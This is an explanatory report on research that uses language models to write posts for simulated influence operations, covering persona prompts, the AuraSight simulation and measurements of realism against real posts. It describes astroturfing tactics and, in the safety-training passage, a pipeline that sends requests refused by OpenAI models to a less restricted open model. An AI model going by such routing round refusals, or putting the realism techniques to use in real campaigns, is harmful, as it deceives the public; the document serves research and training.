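# Using language models to write the posts in simulated influence operations: how it is done, how realistic it is, and what the risks are

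## Why researchers simulate influence operations with generated posts

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what the public thinks or does. Its basic tool on social media is the fake account, which might claim to belong to a nurse in Ohio or a student in Lyon while someone paid by a government, a party or a company writes its posts. Researchers who study such campaigns increasingly build their own inside closed, simulated social networks, where large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, write the posts for both the propagandists and the ordinary users.

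Definitions of influence operations vary slightly. Meier (2023), in *Social Media Influence Operations*, describes a concerted effort to interfere with how an adversary makes sense of events, using the technical means that platforms offer. Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" and treats fake accounts as central to it. Academic papers often say "information operation". In practice, deception about who is speaking matters more than whether the message is false. According to Tech Policy Press' *Old meets new in online influence*, Meta acts against these networks because their accounts pretend to be other people, regardless of what they post. The company has reported taking down more than 200 networks since 2017, including some involved in espionage and organised harassment.

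An influence campaign can use a platform's posts, reposts, quotes and replies in different ways. Suppose someone wants a coastal town to believe that a planned desalination plant will kill its fishery. That claim is the campaign's narrative. One operator account (an account that works for the campaign) posts it with a photograph of dead fish. Thirty others repost it, which shows the unchanged post to their own followers and makes it look popular. Another quotes the mayor's announcement, reposting it with a sneering comment. The rest reply under the local paper's stories, where people who follow none of these accounts will see the replies. If residents take the accounts for neighbours, the campaign has achieved astroturfing, a false show of grassroots support. A real campaign can rely on replies alone. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, found at least 686 accounts on X that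 used language models to answer real users' posts about US elections.

### What real data cannot supply

Much of the research on influence operations relies on data disclosed by Twitter, now X. By 2023 the platform had shared more than 141 datasets covering 21 countries, according to *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023). Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) report in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* that the platform then shut down the interface researchers had used to collect posts, and new data became prohibitively expensive. They published a collection of 26 campaigns that the platform had attributed to 16 state actors, along with more than 13 million posts by 303,000 comparison accounts. In October 2026, *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) still used the same 26 campaigns.

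More data would not settle which accounts belong to a campaign. Only the platform supplies the positive labels. For the negative ones, Seckin and colleagues used accounts that had posted the same hashtags as the operators on the same days. They acknowledge that if an operator once used #crypto, the comparison group may contain a ring of cryptocurrency spammers, and a detector that correctly finds the ring will be scored as raising a false alarm. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) used an even looser criterion. For the 2020 US presidential debates, it counted as organic every accessible tweet from a three-week period that matched a few keywords, including tweets from any operation Twitter had missed. Reading the posts does not help much either, because Facebook's investigators have seen campaigns recycle real people's posts and real people unwittingly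 share memes that operators made, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. In a simulation, the researcher assigns every account its role, so the labels are correct by construction.

Simulation also avoids putting real users at risk. In *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide to language models for researchers, Barolo (2026) notes that live experiments with ranking algorithms or moderation rules can harm users and run into ethical and legal limits. Exposing unwitting users to covert propaganda to measure its effect would be much harder to defend.

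### From agents that follow rules to agents that write

Agent-based models simulate a society as many individual actors who follow rules, and the overall pattern emerges from their interactions. Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation, from the early 1970s, are the classic example. To simulate the spread of information, modellers adapted models of epidemics and forest fires. In the forest-fire version, each user is a tree. A user who passes the information on is "burning" and may set followers alight, while one who declines is "burnt" and drops out. Oliveri, Dey and Gadek (2025), in *Simulating Online Behaviours and Threat Patterns for Training against Influence Operations*, refined this model so that the chance of sharing also depends on the type of user, the topic and the hour of the day. They used it to reproduce astroturfing and the use of corrupted influencers.

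In such a network, a post is only a topic and a probability. The model therefore can't distinguish a clumsy post from a clever one, replies can't address the point made in the post above, and trainees have nothing to read. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, add that social scientists had complained for decades that "if-then" agents leave out beliefs, memories and storytelling, which are much of what propaganda works on.

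Researchers soon used language models to fill this gap. In 2022 Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in *Social Simulacra*, populated an imitation of Reddit with generated conversations and asked people to tell them from real ones. Their *Generative Agents* followed in 2023, with characters that kept memories and made plans in a small world modelled on the game The Sims. The term "generative agent" is now used for a simulated actor whose text, and often whose choice of action, comes from a language model. Later simulations covered whole platforms. *Y Social* (2024) generates interactions and content together so that researchers can run what-if tests, and OASIS, which Yang and colleagues published the same year, imitates existing social networks.

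OASIS remains in use, and *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) adapts it. In that paper's runs, every agent first publishes one post, so that no agent gains an advantage by posting first on an empty platform. The simulation then advances in steps. In each step, the agents take turns posting and commenting, and the program records who interacted with whom.

### What steers the text

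A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the post is complete. Researchers steer the result by choosing the text they give the model, and sometimes by altering the model itself.

The system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before everything else. In a simulation it usually holds the persona, which describes the account's identity, views and manner. The persona might be a retired fisherman who distrusts the council and never uses capital letters. The posts on the account's feed and the request to write a reply come after the system prompt. Researchers can also include examples for the model to imitate, such as three real posts by fishermen. These examples don't change the model, so they only help with requests that include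 them. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on new text, perhaps thousands of real posts, until it is more likely to write that way. Some methods need less computation because they train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

Developers fine-tune most language models to be helpful assistants before releasing them to the public. Barolo attributes a common flaw in simulated arguments to this step. The arguments tend to drift towards consensus, which real ones on social media often don't.

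Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so two accounts with identical prompts will write the same post. Higher temperatures make posts more varied but, past some point, nonsensical.

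### Four uses and what each asks of the text

Training exercises are the most practical use. Trainers write a scenario and play the attackers, and the trainees (journalists, company security teams, government analysts) have to notice the attack and respond. Hicks, Farag and Carley (2026), in *Synthetic social media creation for social-cybersecurity training*, ask for data that are realistic, dynamic and controllable. To be controllable, the posts have to push the narrative the trainer chose and stay consistent with a world that is often invented. AuraSight, for example, is a made-up conflict over a song-writing contest. A thesis by Hicks describes a planning tool for this purpose, in which trainers lay out events, actors, accounts and narratives and set the credibility and stance of the accompanying news articles. Variety is harder to achieve, and it matters because trainees who see many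 near-identical posts will learn to recognise the simulator. Oliveri, Gadek and colleagues, in *SocialForge*, found that simply asking a language model for posts on a broadly sketched scenario gives too little variety.

To test a coordination detector, generated posts need the right statistical resemblances, whether or not a person would find them convincing, because the detector looks for groups of accounts whose posts are unusually alike in text, links or timing. One signal in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* is a tweet of more than six words that more than two accounts duplicate more than ten times. A simulated campaign in which a language model rewords every copy will never trigger this signal, though a real campaign that pastes its messages would. A simulation can just as easily err the other way. If one model writes every account's posts, the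 organic accounts (those that represent ordinary users) share its habits too and may look coordinated.

What a simulation must get right depends on the tactic being studied. A researcher might ask whether a campaign with fifty accounts is more effective when it reposts or when it replies. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* lists repeated liking and unliking as a known way to game a platform's ranking. A simulation of that method needs a faithful ranking system but could use placeholder posts, because a like has no text. When the tactic is replying, the result depends on whether simulated users respond to wording roughly as people do.

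Estimating effects on opinion is the most ambitious use, and the one where realistic posts alone help least. The simulated audience has to change its mind when, and only when, a real one would. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites somewhat encouraging earlier work, in which agents with demographic profiles replicated 76% of a set of experimental findings in marketing and mirrored the spread of answers in large surveys. It also cites studies in which agents varied less than humans do and gave different results when researchers repeated a test. Too little variation is a serious defect here because a campaign may need to persuade only a few unusual people. Researchers also have no agreed figure for the effect of real operations to check their estimates against. Meier notes that studies disagree about how effective those operations are,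 with some finding strong limits and others tangible consequences.

### Three meanings of "realistic"

"Realistic" therefore has to mean more than one thing. Textual realism is how closely generated posts resemble real ones in wording, tone, topic and variety. Fidelity is how closely the whole simulation reproduces measured patterns of a real platform, such as how much people post and how far posts spread. Operational validity, a narrower notion that Larooij and Törnberg take from the simulation scholar Robert Sargent, requires a model's output to have "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose". A simulation can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike on a comment draws more of the same, was stronger among agents in OASIS than it is among humans. The agents' comments might read well, but anyone who used the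 agents to estimate the effect of a few hundred fake likes would probably overestimate it.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that much of the field validates its simulations by checking the wrong thing. When a simulation tests a ranking algorithm, they write, posts that match the style of real ones are weak evidence that it is valid, and researchers should check how the simulated users share, form ties and react to what they see. That seems right for ranking algorithms. But a detector that reads text responds to wording, so a simulation that tests one is valid for that purpose only if its posts read like real ones.

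Their review covers 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour, including but not limited to influence operations. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as whether someone found the output believable, and 22 used such checks as their primary method. Some used GPT-4 to judge the output. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which the reviewers count as progress over older agent-based models. Fourteen relied mainly on reproducing well-known social patterns such as echo chambers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models' training text includes the research that described those patterns, and a model may be repeating it. Nearly all the studies steered their agents with prompts alone, without fine-tuning, and most reported a single run, although the same prompt can produce different text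 each time.

Cost explains part of this. The reviewers estimate that a modest simulation (100 agents, ten model calls each per step, 100 steps) costs $5 with GPT-4.1 nano, the cheapest OpenAI model in June 2025. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the full GPT-4.1, each run costs $100 and the set costs $100,000. The review gives the total as half a million, but its own prices do not support that figure. As a result of these costs, according to an earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), none of the studies had carried out the sensitivity analysis needed to judge whether its results were reliable.

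The review is limited because one person did the coding and the literature search dates from March 2025. The field has grown a great deal since then. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone, and it says the validation gap still gets far too little attention. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a validation crisis and compares its simulated comments with what the actual users did. Some newer work is also more careful about repeating runs. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) averages every result over several runs, reports the spread, and releases the data from each run so that others can recompute the numbers.

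## How a persona and a narrative become a post, a quote or a reply

In many simulations, ordinary code selects which account acts, what it talks about and whom it answers, and a language model then writes the text. The simulation of AuraSight, the made-up song-writing contest mentioned above, works this way. Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, used it to generate 77,037 posts by 45,745 accounts on an imitation of X.

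In the scenario, a singer named Oliver wins the contest. He is a national of Odria but represents Ethal, both invented countries, and some Ethalians resent this. The accounts belong to fans, critics and news organisations in both countries.

### Building the accounts

Ng and Carley wrote 169 personas by hand. Each persona specifies the account's community (such as Ethalian fans), some default narratives, a stance for or against Oliver, and ranges for its activity, such as 3 to 10 posts, 2 to 5 reposts and 1 to 5 replies per run. They then had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, invent more personas from these, until there were about 270 accounts for each handwritten persona. Few accounts can have been as active as those ranges suggest, since the finished simulation has only 1.7 posts per account.

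A fuller write-up by Ng (2026), in *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, adds a name, a nationality, a tone (authoritative, formal, casual or journalistic), a list of permitted actions and a flag that marks some accounts as leaders. It reprints the 2025 paper's measurements but lists a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, so it is unclear which model wrote the posts.

An account made up for this report illustrates the rest of the procedure. Tamsin is a retired piano teacher from Ethal who likes Oliver and writes casually. Her narrative is that the winning song is simple enough for a beginner to play.

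### Choosing when to act and whom to answer

In Ng's version, time advances in steps, and at each step the program decides at random whether Tamsin acts. It multiplies her baseline probability of acting by a fatigue factor, so a baseline of 20% and a factor of 0.5 give her a 10% chance. Once she has used up her quota of actions, her chance is zero. The fatigue factor doesn't apply to accounts that represent bots, and some of them post on a fixed timetable.

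The program then picks a topic. Each topic's probability is a weighted sum of three shares: the account's initial interest in the topic, how recently the account dealt with it, and its popularity across the network. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the simple-song narrative has shares of 80%, 50% and 10%. Tamsin then picks it with a probability of 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.02, or 57%. If the whole network starts arguing about Oliver's nationality, that topic's popularity will sometimes lead her to join in.

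AuraSight decides whom she answers by preferential attachment, a rule under which an account's chance of gaining a new connection is proportional to the number it already has. If three accounts have 6, 3 and 1 connections, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the first is chosen, it then has 7 of 11 connections, and its chance rises to 64%. Small early leads grow, and the network ends up with a few hubs and many accounts that hardly anyone answers. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert used this mechanism in 1999 to explain why many real networks have this structure.

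AuraSight restricts the candidates to accounts in the same community or with the same narratives. Because this produces very separate clusters, Ng and Carley also tried looser mixtures, and Ng's final version uses one of them. The chance that account i connects to account j is:

0.6 × (j's share of the connections in i's community) + 0.3 × (j's share of the total leader weight) + 0.1 ÷ (number of other accounts)

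The first term is zero if j belongs to another community, and the second is zero if j isn't a leader. In a network of 1,001 accounts, Tamsin has a 3.6% chance of choosing an ordinary fan who has 6 of the community's 100 connections. The chance is 9.6% if that fan is also one of five equally weighted leaders, and 0.01% for an account from the other community.

AuraSight's underlying engine, SynSM, comes from Hicks (2025), *AI-Enabled Social Cyber Maneuver Detection and Creation*. SynX is the part that imitates X. Hicks's version picks a post to respond to rather than an account. Every post up to a day old is available, and after that the chance that a post remains available halves with each further day. Among available posts on the right narrative, the program picks a leader's post one time in three and otherwise favours posts with many reposts, quotes and replies. Taken literally, the printed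 formula gives a post with no responses no chance of being picked on popularity, so only leaders' posts could ever get a first response.

### Writing the words

When Tamsin writes an original post, the model receives her persona and narratives in the system prompt, along with a request for a post. If an account has several narratives, the post uses one of them. For example, the model might write, "Worked out Oliver's song at the piano this morning. Four chords and one cheeky key change. My first-years could manage it. #AuraSight"

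Suppose the program picks the account Dalvo for Tamsin to answer. Dalvo can't stand Oliver but has the same narrative, and has posted: "A beginner could play the winning song. That used to be a reason not to give it a prize." To write the reply, the model needs Dalvo's post as well as everything it had before. Ng and Carley instruct it to respond according to the persona's stance on the narrative and to add the @mention that a reply requires. Tamsin might write: "@dalvo A beginner can play Ode to Joy too. Nobody's asked Beethoven to give anything back."

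A quote starts from much the same material as a reply. Hicks's engine uses the same step for both, in which the model comments on the other account's post. On a real platform, though, a reply addresses Dalvo, while a quote addresses Tamsin's own followers, so a good quote would talk about him: "Apparently it's a scandal that you can play this one at home. Dust off the piano and join the scandal. #AuraSight" If the prompt doesn't specify which one the model is writing, many of the quotes will probably read like misplaced replies.

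A repost needs no model at all, because the program just copies the original.

Hicks's prompts are longer than Ng and Carley's. His system prompt sets up a role-playing exercise to help people recognise manipulation, specifies an output format, and gives the account's name, title, age, race, gender, nationality and biography. It also defines the 16 manoeuvres of BEND, a framework for describing influence tactics, which Hicks adapts for US military training. "Boost", for example, means making a group larger or better connected, and "dismay" means making readers worried, sad or angry. Each post also has its own prompt, which contains the narrative, the manoeuvres to attempt, some suggested hashtags, the account's last three posts and the last three posts by others on the same narrative.

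The manoeuvres also determine the type of post. If they include backing a leader, engaging readers or neutralising a group, the account reposts 40% of the time, replies 13%, quotes 13% and writes an original post 33%.

Hicks can also have the model write several versions of a post and keep the best. Software that detects BEND manoeuvres scores each version. A version missing any intended manoeuvre gets zero, and the others lose a sixteenth of a point for each unintended one. If every version scores zero, the program requests a new batch, up to three times. Since the trainees will use the same software, this helps ensure that they can detect the intended manoeuvres. It also selects for posts that display their tactics more clearly than a real propagandist's might.

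### What each kind of conditioning is meant to control

*Social Simulacra* (2022), the imitation of Reddit described earlier, includes an example of a post written with almost no conditioning. GPT-3 was asked only for an original social media post, and one answer, about considering a career in web development, could have come from anyone. All the conditioning added since then is meant to make a post fit a particular account at a particular moment.

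| Kind of conditioning | What the model might receive for Tamsin | What it is meant to control |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic or political label | Woman, 68, Ethalian | The broad group whose views and manner the post reflects |
| Written persona | A page about her pupils, her late husband and her dislike of talent shows | Individuality, and consistency from one post to the next |
| Stance | In favour of Oliver | Which side she takes |
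| Narrative | A beginner could play the winning song | The claim she makes or responds to |
| Tone instruction | Casual | Vocabulary, emotion and difficulty |
| Past posts | Her last three posts, or other people's | A style to copy, or repetition to avoid |
| Memory | Dalvo was rude to her yesterday | Continuity over time |
| Current feed | The posts at the top of her screen | What she reacts to |

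Demographic labels are easy to produce, and researchers can match them to a population. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) takes its mix of demographic traits from the US Census and places its agents on a real Twitter network. But the model has to fill in everything else from what it has learned about, say, 68-year-old women in general, and that may be more accurate for some groups than for others. *MOSAIC* (2025), which simulates the spread and moderation of misinformation, reports that its agents were better at imitating the more common demographic groups.

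A written persona supplies more of the detail, but a person or a program has to write it. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a method in which a program draws a basic profile (age, gender, education, occupation, income and so on) from census data in realistic combinations, and a language model expands it into a full character. The basic profiles match the census, but the model makes up the hobbies, grudges and turns of phrase, so thousands of personas may share the same stereotype of, say, an accountant.

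*Synthia* (2025) starts from real people instead. It takes users' posts from Bluesky, a platform similar to X, and strips out handles, links, email addresses and phone numbers. A model then writes a first-person backstory for each user. When users had fewer than 100 posts in two years, the backstories were very short or the model made things up. Many users of any platform post far less than that, so this method will tend to produce a population of frequent posters.

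Stance and narrative are easy to confuse. Tamsin and Dalvo have the same narrative but opposite stances, so a model given only the narrative could not determine which of them was pleased about it. For operator accounts, the narrative is the campaign's message. It has to be specific because a vague brief leads to similar posts, as Oliveri and colleagues found with broad scenarios.

Including past posts in a prompt can lead the model either to imitate them or to avoid repeating them. Ng's prompt shows the model the last three messages on the narrative without saying what to do with them, and models often imitate examples presented this way. Hicks shows the model similar messages and tells it to say something different. Ng's approach should make accounts sound more alike and Hicks's less, though neither author isolates this effect. Ng and Carley compared tone instructions given as general guidelines,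 sample posts and numerical targets, and found that all three brought the posts somewhat closer to real ones.

Memory and a feed matter most when a simulation runs for many steps. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a record of its past interactions, recommended posts, and the reposts and comments that its earlier posts attracted. An operator account can therefore reuse a slogan that did well. When material is too long to fit in every prompt, a program can look up the relevant passages and insert only those. *AURORA* (Marigliano and Carley, 2025) uses this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, to build more realistic populations.

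### Personas that dictate the framing

Tamsin's persona doesn't include how she would retell a news story about burglary, so the model would have to infer that from who she is. Researchers can also specify this in the persona, as Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) did for most of the 21 personas they gave to GPT-4o in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*.

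The left-wing persona has instructions to highlight inequality and corporate exploitation, frame the material as a call for collective action, and play down free markets and individual responsibility. The right-wing persona has roughly the opposite instructions. The lifestyle influencer must reframe everything around trends and add emojis, and the young parent must remove or play down anything unsuitable for children.

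Maurya and colleagues took ten news articles of 100 to 200 words and put each one through a chain of 30 successive rewrites. At each step, an automated auditor counted how many of ten factual questions about the original article could no longer be answered from the latest version. They classed each chain's average count as a factual error if it was 1 or less, a lie if it was between 1 and 3, and propaganda if it was higher. Of the 210 combinations of persona and article, 66 reached the propaganda level when the same persona was used for all 30 rewrites, compared with 179 of 210 when each chain used a random mix of personas.

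The paper concludes that personas can reproduce human-like motivated reasoning, the habit of bending information to fit one's beliefs. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because the model was instructed to bend the information and did so. The scoring also counts an omitted fact the same as a falsified one, and omissions seem to account for much of the measured distortion. The young parent had the worst average score, 5.48, and the crime article was the most distorted. A parent who cuts the murder statistics from a crime report omits several facts, but "propaganda" is a poor description of that. A sensationalist news agency told to exaggerate averaged only between 2 and 3, as did a persona whose stated goal was to create conflict, and a persona that was free to misunderstand technical terms scored below 2.

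Maurya and colleagues didn't run the same 21 identities without the editing instructions, which would have been a fairer test of how much distortion identity alone produces.

Dictated framing is less of a problem for operator accounts, because real propagandists also work from instructions, and a trainer who needs a slanted account can ask for the slant. It is more of a problem for organic accounts if the researcher wants to learn how ordinary people would distort a message, because the prompt already specifies the distortion.

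### Other choices that shape the text

In AuraSight, code chooses the action and the model only writes, so any tight clusters of accounts result from the attachment rule. Orlando and colleagues let the model choose the action too. Their simulation has 50 agents, ten of them operators, and at each of 50 steps the agents decide whether to post, comment, repost or follow someone. If the operators start reposting each other without being instructed to, that is evidence of how the model behaves.

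Hicks prefers to use code to choose whom each account interacts with because it scales better. A model choosing from the whole network would need a description of every account, which he considers unwieldy even with a few dozen. If each of AuraSight's 45,745 accounts chose once, the model would have to read about 2.1 billion descriptions. Orlando and colleagues avoid most of this by showing each agent only a selection of recommended posts. Code also prevents errors in the links between accounts. Hicks's program adds all mentions and web addresses itself because the model has no information about which accounts or pages exist, whereas Ng and Carley have the model insert them.

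Ng and Carley set the temperature to 0 to reduce variability, so any variety has to come from the prompts. The last three messages in Ng's later prompt add some, because they keep changing. A higher temperature would produce variety more easily but make runs harder to reproduce.

AuraSight's model also draws hashtags and links from a common pool, though it may invent others. Shared hashtags make separate posts look like one conversation, as they do on X. But every prompt includes an instruction to use hashtags, and the generated posts had nearly four times as many as real posts. A common pool also makes it harder to distinguish a coordinated campaign from a crowd of unconnected users. In Ng's analysis of AuraSight, simulated humans and bots coordinated through hashtags almost equally, as one would expect if they all pick from the same list.

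Length gets less attention. The prompts that Ng and Carley and Hicks print set no limit, so the length of a post depends on what the model has learned about tweets. A researcher who needs a strict limit can state it in the prompt, but models write in tokens and are poor at counting characters. Cutting the text off at the limit can leave broken sentences. It is safer to have the program reject posts that are too long and request new ones, but each retry requires another call to the model.

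Safety training, the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, affects both what the model writes and whether it writes anything. Ng and Carley attribute the near-total absence of insults and swearing in AuraSight's posts to it. Hicks found that OpenAI's models refused some negative manoeuvres and topics, and he didn't try to trick them into complying. His output format includes a field in which the model can decline. When GPT-4o-mini does so, the program sends the request to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that he ran on his own computer and chose partly because it has few such restrictions. Mixtral therefore writes a disproportionate share of the nastiest posts. A classifier trained on such data to recognise hostile manoeuvres might partly be learning to tell Mixtral's writing from GPT's.

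## Generated posts measured against real ones

To check how closely the posts in AuraSight, the simulated quarrel over a song contest, resemble real ones, Ng and Carley compared them with their earlier analysis of about 5 billion posts by 200 million X users, which sorted the users into bots and humans. For each group, they counted certain kinds of words and other features per post.

By these counts, real bots and real humans write similarly, and AuraSight's accounts differ from both. AuraSight's posts averaged 1.38 first-person pronouns (words such as "I" and "my"), compared with 0.71 for real bots and 0.73 for real humans. They averaged 1.93 hashtags, compared with 0.54 and 0.49, and mentioned other users less often. They had almost no emotional words, averaging 0.003 positive and 0.01 negative words per post, compared with about 3 and 1.5 in real posts. Abusive words occurred at about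 a hundredth of the real rate, and there was no swearing.

The excess of hashtags probably comes from AuraSight's prompts. *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* (2025) found that posts generated by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, had too few hashtags but mentioned other users about as often as real posts do.

The emotion counts are harder to explain. At 0.003 positive words per post, the whole simulation would contain about 230, even though many of its accounts are Oliver's fans. A total that low suggests the software may have handled generated and real posts differently.

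### What one more line in the prompt changed

Ng and Carley then tried to close five of the gaps by adding a line to the prompt, in three versions: a guideline, an example and a numerical target. For negative sentiment, the guideline was to use negative terms and language, the example was a complaint that Oliver's voice gets annoying after a few songs, and the target was an average of 1.56 to 1.59 negative words per sentence.

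| Feature | Real bots / humans | Original prompt | Guideline | Example | Numerical target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Abusive words | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Swear words | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Negative words | 1.56 / 1.59 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Positive words | 2.88 / 3.10 | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

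Reading difficulty and abuse came close to their levels in real posts. The amount of swearing hardly changed, even when the example contained two swear words. The best prompt closed a little over a third of the gap between generated and real posts in negative words, and less than a fifth of the gap in positive ones. Examples did best or tied for best on every feature, but by small margins. Numerical targets worked badly for sentiment, which is unsurprising because the model writes posts one at a time and cannot count words across thousands of them.

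The experiment used only GPT-4.1-mini and one invented event, while the real posts were about other subjects. Some of the differences could therefore come from the topic, since people arguing about their country's singer may well write "we" and "our" more than people discussing a storm. Ng and Carley also changed one feature at a time, so they didn't test whether a prompt with all five additions would produce posts that were realistic in every respect or very strange.

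### Replies to the same post

A fairer test has the model answer a post that a real person also answered. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) runs this test on German and English posts about politics from the first half of 2023. For each user, the model receives three posts and the user's real replies, with the replies presented as the model's own. It then answers a fourth post and is instructed to keep the same style and views.

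Münker and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B, a small open model, with the prompt alone and again after fine-tuning it on 5,000 such examples per language. The fine-tuning took about 100 minutes on a single graphics card. The users in the test were not in the training data, so the model had to learn how people reply in general. The published dataset has 1,000 cases per language, each with the real reply, a reply generated with the prompt alone and a reply from the fine-tuned model.

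To compare the three kinds of reply, the researchers measured many features of each text, such as its readability, parts of speech and emotions. They averaged each feature over all the replies of one kind and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists of averages. A score of 1 means the averages are in the same proportions.

Fine-tuned replies scored closer to real ones on every set of features in both English and German. On style and complexity, the English score rose from 0.84 to 0.90, but the German score rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. Grammar scores rose from about 0.95 to between 0.97 and 0.98. The biggest improvement was in how the replies cluster by meaning, where the German score rose from 0.80 to 0.97 and the English score from 0.90 to 0.96.

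A score of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds. Almost any two collections of English text will have grammatical averages in similar proportions, because both contain far more nouns than conjunctions. Münker and colleagues give no score for two separate samples of real replies, which would show how high a perfect imitation could score. Even where the scores were high, the prompted replies differed noticeably from the real ones. They were more positive, and they used conjunctions differently, which the researchers read as a sign of more complicated sentences.

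The researchers also trained classifiers to sort replies into real, prompted and fine-tuned. They report F1 for each class, which combines the share of texts given that label that belong to the class with the share of texts in the class that get the label. Guessing among three equally common classes would score about 0.33, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier with the best average scored 0.83 on prompted replies in German and 0.80 in English. It scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on real and fine-tuned replies, so it confused those much more often. A simpler classifier that looked only at which words occur still scored 0.78 on prompted English replies, so much of what distinguishes them is vocabulary.

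### How far the results carry over to another language

The same group ran a stricter test, in which the wording itself had to match, in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2026). They had an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, write posts as named politicians and replies as ordinary X users.

The main measure was BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a generated text shares more words and phrases with the real one.

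| | BLEU, prompted | BLEU, fine-tuned | Length relative to real text, prompted | Length relative to real text, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 | 0.085 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| English replies | 0.019 | 0.239 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| German posts | 0.009 | 0.025 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| German replies | 0.005 | 0.021 | 1.96 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning helped most with English replies and barely improved the wording of German ones. The researchers think the model saw much less German than English in its original training. They also had only 185,000 German replies to choose from, compared with 17.8 million in English. They advise against running a simulation in a setting where its parts haven't been fitted and checked. A team that validated its simulated Americans would have to repeat that work for a campaign aimed at Germans.

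The English figure of 0.239 is surprisingly high, given how many different replies a person could write to a politician. The study kept only the most active users, and the figure may be high because they repeat themselves. The *Next Reply* dataset leaves out the most frequent repliers so that a model can't succeed by memorising individual habits.

Both datasets also exclude posts with links, and the stricter test drops texts under 32 characters. Much real political argument consists of short jeers and shared articles, and influence operations often exist to spread links. Neither test can therefore measure how realistically a simulated operator shares links.

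### Reactions to Spanish news

The largest of these comparisons, *Evaluating the Realism of LLM-powered Social Agents* (Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor et al., 2026), used 5,631 items published by five Spanish news outlets in January 2021 and 58,555 real reactions to them from X and the outlets' websites. Each of five open models wrote one reaction for every real one. The prompt gave the model the news text and an invented person's name, age, occupation, education, interests and personality traits.

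The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 16,567 other Spanish posts and replies and repeated the exercise. They counted hateful replies, classified sentiment, and calculated MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how well two collections of text overlap in meaning. MAUVE falls if the generated replies include things real people don't write or omit things they do.

| Model | Hateful replies out of 58,555, before → after fine-tuning | Positive replies, before → after | MAUVE, before → after |
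|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 → 6 | 24% → 20% | 0.010 → 0.011 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 → 3,218 | 40% → 9% | 0.009 → 0.182 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6 → 24 | 19% → 17% | 0.008 → 0.010 |
| Qwen3 | 1 → 1,516 | 63% → 16% | 0.007 → 0.143 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 → 9 | 93% → 7% | 0.014 → 0.013 |

Human annotators had marked 4.03% of the real reactions in the wider collection as hateful. At that rate, 58,555 reactions would include about 2,360 hateful ones, but before fine-tuning no model produced more than six. Among the real reactions, 9% were positive and 63% negative. GPT-OSS's replies to a month of pandemic news were 93% positive, while those from Llama and the larger Mistral were slightly more negative than the real ones. All five models produced too few neutral replies.

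The hate figures need some care because a classifier, rather than a person, labelled the generated replies. When Buitrago López and colleagues tested it on real comments, it found only 46% of the hateful ones, and its reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged just under 1% of the others. At those error rates, it would flag about 2.7% of the real reactions, although 4.03% are hateful. Fine-tuned Qwen3 nearly matches that 2.7%, at 2.6%, while fine-tuned Mistral 7B is about twice as high, at 5.5%. This comparison assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on generated text, which nobody has checked.

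The same error rates make the original models look even less like a real audience. If 58,555 real people all wrote harmless comments, the classifier would still wrongly flag about 500 as hateful. The models' replies produced six flags at most. They lack both hateful comments and the rough, ambiguous ones that software mistakes for hate.

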